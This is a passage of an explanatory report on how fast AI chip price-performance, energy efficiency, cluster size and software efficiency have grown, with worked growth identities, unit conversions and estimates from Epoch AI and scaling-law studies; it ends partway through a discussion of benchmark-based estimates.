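# Can AI hardware and software keep improving at their recent rate? The evidence, and how it compares with the fastest technologies in history

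## What is improving, and how its speed is measured

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks, or mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network. During training, a cluster of chips processes a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers slightly at each step to bring the network's outputs closer to what the developers want. Pre-training is the first, general stage, which uses large amounts of data. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape skills and behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

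The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to progress in the most advanced systems: computing power, better algorithms and data. Each improves at its own speed and could hit its own limits, so a forecast needs a separate measure for each.

### The quantities

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, counts only the training of a system's final version and excludes failed runs and earlier experiments. Because training compute is a total, it doesn't depend on how many chips share the work or how long they take. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

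*Price-performance* is the number of calculations a piece of hardware can do per second, divided by its price in dollars.

*Energy efficiency* is the number of calculations per second a chip performs for each watt of electrical power, much as a car's fuel efficiency is the distance it covers on a litre of fuel. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses this unit. A chip can improve faster on one of these two measures than on the other, and which matters more depends on whether a developer is shorter of money or electricity.

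*Software efficiency* describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better algorithms and better data both raise it, although many sources call all of these gains "algorithmic progress". An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. Better software shifts the whole curve to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute to reach. The gain in efficiency is the ratio of the compute needed before the shift to the compute needed after it.

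*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a chosen base year. For example, if a training run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a capability that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the base year's methods, software efficiency has tripled, and the run counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term differently, for the inference compute that runs AI systems as researchers.

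### The growth identity

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula for estimating training compute from the hardware. With chips in place of their processor cores, it reads:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically achieve around 30–50% utilisation.

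The number of chips times their peak speed equals the money in the hardware times its price-performance. Substituting this, and multiplying by software efficiency, gives effective compute as a product of five terms. When quantities multiply, so do their yearly factors (the number by which each is multiplied in a year). Hence:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in training time and utilisation × growth in software efficiency

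This example applies the identity to invented round numbers. In year one, a developer uses $100 million of chips, and each dollar buys 10 billion FLOP per second. The training run lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A year later, the developer uses $200 million of chips, each dollar buys 15 billion FLOP per second, and the run lasts 125 days, again at 40% utilisation, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute has grown 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 3.75x. If software efficiency has also doubled over the year, effective compute has grown 7.5x.

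Epoch AI breaks growth in training compute into chip numbers, chip speed and training time. It calculates each factor's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of its yearly increase, expressed as a multiple, by the sum of all three logarithms. By the same method, spending and software each account for 34% of the growth in the invented case, price-performance for 20% and the longer training run for 11%.

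The identity gives the wrong result if an analyst counts the same gain twice. "Spending" above means the purchase price of the chips in use. Rental spending already includes training time, because a developer who rents chips by the hour pays more for a longer run. A forecasting model from Epoch AI avoids double counting by using the total FLOP that a chip delivers over its working life per dollar of its price, so it needs no separate term for time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the identity to estimate growth in investment, dividing growth in compute by growth in hardware performance. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it attributes any growth in training time to investment.

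Hardware gains can be difficult to separate from software gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a company that adds chips to a cluster, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because the larger network is harder to manage, and then restores it to 60% through better programming. The engineers may well record this as a 1.5x software gain. But someone who has already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation, and then multiplies by 1.5, counts the restored utilisation twice.

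The identity is easiest to use when a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but some improvements do not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at about 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at about 10^25. With such an algorithm, measured software efficiency rises as runs get larger, even if nobody has had a new idea. The factors still multiply, but they are no longer independent, so a halt in the growth of training compute would also slow growth in the software term.

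### Converting between units

Sources state the same speed as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, often "OOMs") per year. For a yearly factor *f*, the conversions are:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *f*

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *f*

A quantity that grows 3x a year doubles every 12 × log 2 ÷ log 3 = 7.6 months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) a year, so one that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8x a year.

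| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6x |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 32x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000x |

Falling quantities work the same way. If the compute needed for a fixed capability drops to a third each year, it halves every 7.6 months. Percentages are a poor guide to large declines, because a 99% cut looks only slightly bigger than a 90% cut but is a hundredfold gain rather than a tenfold one.

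Yearly factors calculated from short intervals are suspect. The Epoch AI essay notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. The same improvement every month for a year would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, but two models released a month apart are almost no evidence of a yearly trend.

### Cheaper units and more units

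Training compute can grow because each calculation costs less or because developers pay for more calculations. Only the first is an improvement in technology in the ordinary sense. The famous historical cases of rapid improvement mostly concern unit costs. Genome sequencing, the best-known extreme case, became famous for the falling price of sequencing one genome. It should be compared with AI price-performance, or with price-performance combined with software efficiency, because growth in total training compute also includes increased spending.

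A unit cost can fall for as long as engineers find improvements, but spending on training cannot outgrow the world economy forever. Simple extrapolation would eventually produce training runs that cost several times world output, so Epoch AI's forecasting model caps the cost of a run at a share of that output.

### Holding a rate and raising it

*Acceleration* here means that the factor by which a quantity grows each year is itself rising. A quantity that grows 3x one year, 4x the next and 5x the year after goes 1, 3, 12, 60, and its line on a graph with a logarithmic scale bends upwards. A quantity that triples every year goes 1, 3, 9, 27. Its yearly gains of 2, 6 and 18 get larger, so in everyday speech it is accelerating, but its yearly factor stays at 3. This is steady exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on the same graph.

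Tadepalli puts this formally. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *g* its proportional growth rate. Progress accelerates when *g* rises as *A* rises:

d ln *g* / d ln *A* > 0

The expression is zero under steady exponential growth. Tadepalli counts an acceleration as self-sustaining only if the expression stays above some positive value however large *A* becomes. This excludes temporary spurts and growth rates that climb for a while and then settle at a constant.

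The question whether AI can "keep accelerating at its recent rate" is therefore two questions. The first is whether the yearly factor can hold. Even a constant factor would mean enormous change, as the last column of the table shows. The relevant evidence concerns the separate terms of the identity, and whether money, chips, electricity, data and ideas will keep arriving at the present pace. Some terms have limits. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI gives economic reasons why training runs should not lengthen beyond a certain point. When one term stops growing, another may have to grow faster to keep the total growth rate constant. In the invented example, a developer that stops lengthening its runs sees growth in effective compute fall from 7.5x to 6x a year. It could return to 7.5x by, for instance, increasing spending 2.5x a year instead of 2x.

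The other question is whether the yearly factor can keep rising. A long record of growth at a constant factor does not answer it. The evidence would have to be a measured increase in the factor or a mechanism that would produce one, such as AI systems that speed up the research behind their successors. An increase is hard to detect early. If the factor rises from 3x to 4x a year, the total is a third higher after one year than it would have been, which is less than the uncertainty in many estimates of software progress. After five years it is more than four times as high. Even a measured increase would not show whether its cause will persist.

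### Catching up and moving the frontier

Better software lets a developer reach an old capability with less compute or a new one with the same compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes both effects for hardware and software combined. It expresses a model's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts an investment *i* into FLOP and *f*ₐ converts FLOP into performance. As both functions improve, more developers can afford a given performance (the "access effect") and a given investment yields better performance (the "performance effect").

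*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of software progress that need separate measures. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it from release dates, scores on standard tests and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to capabilities that no model had before. Measuring it requires an estimate of how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the same capabilities. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defined effective compute through such a comparison, between the compute used to train the leading models of 2018 and the compute it would have taken to enlarge the models of 2012 until they performed as well. Nobody trained those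 enlarged models, so researchers can only estimate the compute by training small models with the old methods, fitting a curve of performance against compute (a scaling law), and extending the curve.

Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know that the goal is attainable and sometimes know how the leader attained it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Compute estimates usually count only the small model's own training and leave out the larger model's. This kind of distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but it doesn't, on its own, give the leading developer a better model.

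Hernandez and Brown gave a reason why progress at the frontier could instead be faster than catch-up progress. Catch-up measures begin when a capability first appears, so they miss the advances that made it possible. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. A catch-up measure would not count that saving. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, so an estimate of catch-up progress cannot simply be used as an estimate of progress at the frontier.

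### The kinds of evidence

Hardware records are the most direct evidence. Analysts can calculate price-performance and energy efficiency from specifications, prices and sales figures with few assumptions, though they still have to make some choices, such as which chips to count. Epoch AI averages over the chips that customers bought in each quarter, so its figure is lower than that of the best chip on the market. These records show how steady a trend has been, but they don't cover software.

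The broadest measure of software progress comes from statistics on released models. Each model needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often do not disclose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such data to measure both the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. This method captures the combined effect of everything developers changed, but it cannot separate the causes or show how an older design would have performed at ten times the size.

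Researchers can test which changes produced the gains, and whether those gains persist as compute grows, by training the same model with and without a particular change at several sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses this method. Experiments at the size of commercial models are extremely expensive, so conclusions about models that large usually rest on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

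Inference prices show what customers pay for a given level of capability. They are public and updated often, but a fall in price can come from better software, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes by dividing out the fall in hardware prices and looking only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer in competition with others.

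The history of other technologies provides base rates for how fast costs fall, how long fast periods last and how often a rate rises instead of holding steady. These base rates show how unusual a forecast for AI is, but they can't establish whether AI will follow the same pattern. Supply studies estimate how much electricity, chip production, money and data will be available by a given year. A firm limit on one of these can rule out a trend, but finding no such limit shows only that the trend is possible.

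The most direct way to study acceleration is to model how research effort improves software efficiency. These models use a parameter called the returns to research, or *r*. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power *r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* = 1 and quadruples if *r* = 2. Researchers can use this relation to work out whether AI systems that do research would make progress speed up or fade. The models give exact conditions for acceleration, but *r* has to be calculated from estimates of past software progress and research effort, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the answer uncertain too.

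## Records of chips and computing clusters

### Growth in training compute

The training compute of frontier language models (the largest at any given time) has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026. Epoch AI also finds that training compute across AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending.

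A few unusual models can distort a trend line. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs, used most of their compute to simulate games that served as training data. Epoch AI left them out of a study of frontier models because including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute, based on the ten largest models since 2018, gives these results:

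| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack a figure for one or more factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown. The result is fairly stable under other analysis choices. The largest change comes from starting in 2017, which raises the chip-speed factor to about 1.6x.

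More chips and longer runs, which are both forms of expansion, together account for 73% of the growth. Run length is also close to a limit, since Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach an economic maximum of about nine months by around 2027.

Faster chips also cost more. The release price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Cheaper computing therefore explains less of the growth than the 27% in the table. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5x a year. If compute grew 5x a year over the same period, the amount of computing each dollar bought grew about 1.4x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that would account for 22% of the growth in compute, and higher spending would account for the other 78%.

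All of these trends rest on training runs whose size outsiders can estimate, but there are no public compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but nobody outside the companies can check whether one took place. Chip sales and data centres are easier to observe, so they are better evidence for 2026.

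### Clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 computer systems that could support large training runs. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Yearly factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit calculations per second) | 2.5x | 2.4–2.7x |
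| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5–1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5–1.7x |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9x | 1.8–2.1x |
| Power requirement | 2.0x | 1.6–2.2x |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43x |

Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the leader at the start of the period. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and required 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 newer Nvidia chips, required about 300 megawatts and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

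Performance grew 2.5x a year, with equal contributions from using more chips and using better ones. Cost grew 1.9x a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, or 30% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Part of the apparent improvement in chips therefore came from buying larger and more expensive ones.

Pilz and colleagues found growth of 3.0x a year, rather than 2.5x, when counting only company-owned systems, which handle nearly all large training runs, and measuring each system's speed in its fastest number format. Training runs also lengthened by 1.4x a year. Together, these trends would support growth in training compute of 4.2x a year (3.0 × 1.4), which is within the observed range of 4x to 5x. The largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so developers could also use more of the capacity they already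 owned.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Its cost estimates are also rough, with 90% expected to fall within a factor of three of the true cost. The direction of the trends is secure, but the second digit of each yearly growth factor is less certain.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates this unit by comparing a chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

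Growth in the total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about 6x in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, to about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Price-performance

Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of the chips customers bought each quarter from 2023 to 2025 grew 1.49x a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. To compare chips at equal precision, Epoch multiplies the number of calculations per second by the number of bits in each one. A 4-bit calculation counts half as much as an 8-bit one, so speed gained only by using shorter numbers doesn't count as an improvement.

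Price-performance grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The table shows price-performance as a multiple of the H100's at its late-2025 price.

| Chip | Quarter of purchase | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Q1 2023 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q1 2023 | 0.80 |
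| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q4 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Q4 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Q4 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Q4 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | Q4 2025 | 5.88 |

In early 2023 an H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the older A100. In late 2025 a GB200 offered 76% more than an H100, and a GB300 offered a further 32%. Price cuts helped the H100 compete with these newer chips. According to Epoch AI, its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

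The Google and Amazon figures are not comparable with Nvidia's. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If buyers shift towards in-house chips, average price-performance will jump even if no chip has improved. The switch would save those buyers money, but they could make that saving only once.

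Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is too new for such a comparison. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips by autumn 2026 but, according to Epoch AI, had recognised no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which measures how fast real hardware runs AI workloads, released the third version of its benchmark with results for Hopper and Blackwell but did not yet have any for Rubin. Until independent figures for speed and price are available, any yearly rate of improvement that includes Rubin depends on Nvidia's own specifications.

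Quarterly spending on the chips in the sales dataset rose about 16x between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while price-performance rose 2.5x. Buyers therefore acquired about 40 times as much computing power per quarter. Cheaper computing accounts for 25% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the 22% for training runs and the 30% for leading clusters.

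The evidence best fits a steady trend in cost-effectiveness, with spurts when new generations of chips arrive. The recent rate of 1.49x a year is faster than the 1.32x a year (a doubling every 2.5 years) that Epoch AI reports since the early 2010s, but the two figures use different methods, and the recent one covers just 12 quarters dominated by a single change of generation. A longer comparison by Epoch AI further weakens the case for acceleration. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so it is roughly 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 1.49x a year.

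### Energy efficiency and memory

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Pilz and colleagues calculate that it grew 1.34x a year for AI supercomputers and 1.31x a year from 2013 to 2023 for the most efficient machines on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Improvements in data centre equipment such as cooling contributed less than 5% a year, and almost all of the rest came from the chips.

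Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. On the same page, it reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about three times as many calculations per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is an improvement of 32% a year. This is closer to the slower figure, so about 30% a year is the safer estimate.

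The energy efficiency and price-performance of AI chips have risen at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to. Electricity demand therefore grows roughly in proportion to spending. The cluster data also show this, with cost rising 1.9x a year and power 2.0x. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centre power capacity grew 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts.

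A chip's usefulness depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory per second, as well as on its calculations per second. Bandwidth matters greatly for inference because a chip has to read the model's adjustable numbers from memory to produce each piece of text, and it often waits for them to arrive. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1x a year (interval 4.0x to 4.5x) and reached 70 million terabytes per second.

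For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Both figures are totals for the whole industry, so they reflect larger numbers of chips as well as better ones. The bandwidth figure in particular does not measure improvement per chip.

A newer measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, is meant to reflect what hardware can do for users, so it takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Using this index, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported on 18 November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Agentic inference is the running of models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Hardware may be improving faster for running models than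 the price-performance record suggests. But one year of data from a new index cannot establish a trend, and training depends on memory and communication in different proportions.

### Where the chip gains came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip can run trained models had risen 1,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every year. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the series at about the same rate to 5,000-fold in twelve years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

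| Source of gain | In the 1,000x | In the 5,000x | Share of the 5,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5x | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x | 8% |
| Larger silicon area | – | 2x | 8% |

Better manufacturing processes, the traditional source of progress, account for only a small share of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Nvidia moved from a process labelled "28 nanometres" to one labelled "4 nanometres", which Dally credits with a factor of three in twelve years, or about 1.1x a year. His breakdown probably understates the role of transistors, because matrix units take up space on the chip, and denser silicon makes room for them.

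The number format is the number of bits a chip uses to store each value. In 2012 chips used 32 bits for neural networks. Developers then found that networks tolerate rounding well, and chip designers added support for 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit on a chip. Estimates of the gain depend on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 to 8 bits would give a 4x gain. Dally's figure for that step is 16x, presumably because multiplication circuits shrink faster than the numbers do.

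Overhead takes a smaller share of a chip's energy when each instruction does more arithmetic. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a simple multiply-and-add. Nvidia's tensor cores, units specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers, use about 110 picojoules on arithmetic for each instruction, so the same overhead is only about a fifth of the total.

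Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's A100 introduced hardware that does this when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which doubles the chip's peak speed. The gain applies only to models that developers have adapted to the pattern, and Pilz and colleagues exclude it from their performance figures.

The last factor is packaging, which lets more silicon work together but does not make the silicon itself cheaper or more efficient. A lithography machine can print a chip only up to a certain size. The B200 joins two chips of that maximum size with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so that software can treat them as one. It also has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which transfers 8 terabytes per second. Nvidia connects 72 of these processors in a single rack.

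From the H100 to the B200, headline speed rose much more than the underlying technology improved. The peak in Dally's series rises fivefold, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. Halving the bits per number from 8 to 4 accounts for a factor of two, since the B200's 8-bit peak is 10,000, and doubling the silicon accounts for another. That leaves a gain of about 1.25x, close to the 1.2x implied by Dally's figures for the manufacturing process, which are 2.5x before Blackwell and 3x with it.

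The same adjustment over the whole twelve years, leaving out shorter numbers and sparsity, gives a gain of 12.5 × 3 × 2 = 75x, or 1.43x a year. This is close to the 1.38x a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general at a fixed 16 bits. The yearly doubling in Nvidia's series is therefore compatible with the slower rates in independent records, and most of the gap comes from the falling precision of the calculations.

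Some of these sources can be used only once. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Tensor cores have already removed most of the instruction overhead, and by Dally's figures, eliminating the remaining 30 picojoules would save only about a fifth of the energy. Designers can keep joining chips, but each one adds cost and power demand. Smaller transistors can also keep providing gains, at their slow recent rate, until they reach physical limits.

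Dally nevertheless expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to yield another tenfold gain in efficiency. He gives no date, but if the gain took ten years, efficiency would improve 1.26x a year, well below the yearly doubling in his own record. The price-performance trend relies less on shorter numbers than that record does, because Epoch AI's adjustment for precision already excludes much of the gain from them. Continuing the trend still depends on designers finding successors to the tensor core.

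### AI chips and Moore's law

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes it as the expectation that performance doubles every two years, or grows 1.41x a year. For decades the doubling came from shrinking transistors, which made them faster and reduced the power they used. IBM's Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained the physics of this effect in 1974. The effect faded when designers could no longer remove the heat from ever smaller and faster devices.

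The performance per dollar of AI chips has kept improving at about the old pace of 1.41x a year, with estimates ranging from 1.32x to 1.49x. As smaller transistors contributed less, specialised designs became the main source of the gains and kept the rate roughly steady.

The total 64-bit performance of the fastest machine on the Top500 grew 1.45x a year between 1994 and 2023, according to an earlier study cited by Pilz and colleagues, compared with 2.5x a year for the leading AI supercomputers at 16 bits. They give two reasons for the difference. AI chips improved faster than general-purpose processors because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications that can run in parallel, and companies raised their spending much faster than the governments that had paid for most of the older machines.

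## Estimates of software progress from released models

A chip has a price and specifications, but developers publish no figure for software efficiency, so analysts infer it from released models in two ways. One is to track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. The other is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date, and to count any improvement over time at fixed compute as software progress.

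### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a standard test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho used this comparison in the organization's newsletter to estimate a yearly rate of software progress.

Ho looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute across OpenAI's GPT models, excluding reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting curve gives a rough estimate of the compute an older kind of model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Comparing that with the compute OpenAI actually used gives a total gain of somewhere between 40x and 4,000x over slightly more than five years, or 2x to 5x a year.

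The comparison has errors in both directions. The GPT models behind the curve came out at different times, and the later ones had better software as well as more compute. Some of the gains that the curve attributes to compute therefore came from software, which biases the estimate downward. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it uses more inference compute on each answer than GPT-3 did, and OpenAI may have distilled it from larger models. Its training compute doesn't include the extra inference compute or the compute used to train any larger models, which biases the estimate upward.

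### A scaling law with a time term

For the historical baseline, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Their test texts came from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, which researchers had used for many years, so scores existed for both old and new models. They fitted this equation:

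L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

- L is the loss per token (a word or part of a word).
- N is the model's number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. D is the size of its training dataset.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from having a limited model and limited data.
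- α and β describe how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the publication date, and Y₀ is a reference year.
- α_year and β_year describe how quickly the same errors shrink over time when N and D stay fixed.

Without the two time terms, this is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The time terms make each year equivalent to a larger model and more data. A dataset of size D in year Y has the same effect as a dataset of size D × e^((β_year ÷ β) × (Y − Y₀)) in year Y₀, so effective data doubles every (β ÷ β_year) × ln 2 years. The same reasoning applies to parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better software makes effective compute grow at the sum of the two rates, α_year ÷ α and β_year ÷ β.

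Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which other sources usually round to 3x. The interval depends heavily on the form of the equation. Of the roughly 90 versions the researchers tried, the ten that best predicted data left out of the fit gave a similar central figure, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a gain of 1.6x to 256x a year. A later calculation with updated data, which Ho reports in the newsletter, gives 1.5x to 64x.

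Extending the trend over the whole period from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000x. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x, because nobody trained 2014 designs with as much compute as a direct comparison would require. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than software did. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out post-training, which produced most of the techniques behind chatbots and reasoning models.

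### One scale for many benchmarks

Scores on practical tasks capture post-training gains, but individual benchmarks don't last long. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later ones score near 100%, so each benchmark can separate models for only a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(s × (C − d))

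Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and this overlap allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, or ECI, applies the same method to new models.

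The study then relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the model's software. To find k, the study compares models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods and data. Subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability then gives its b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). The central values are k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

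The value of k is estimated from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies software progress of 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. The estimate also depends on how the same data are fitted. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7x a year, although this method attributes some of the software gains to compute, as in the GPT-3 example. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20x.

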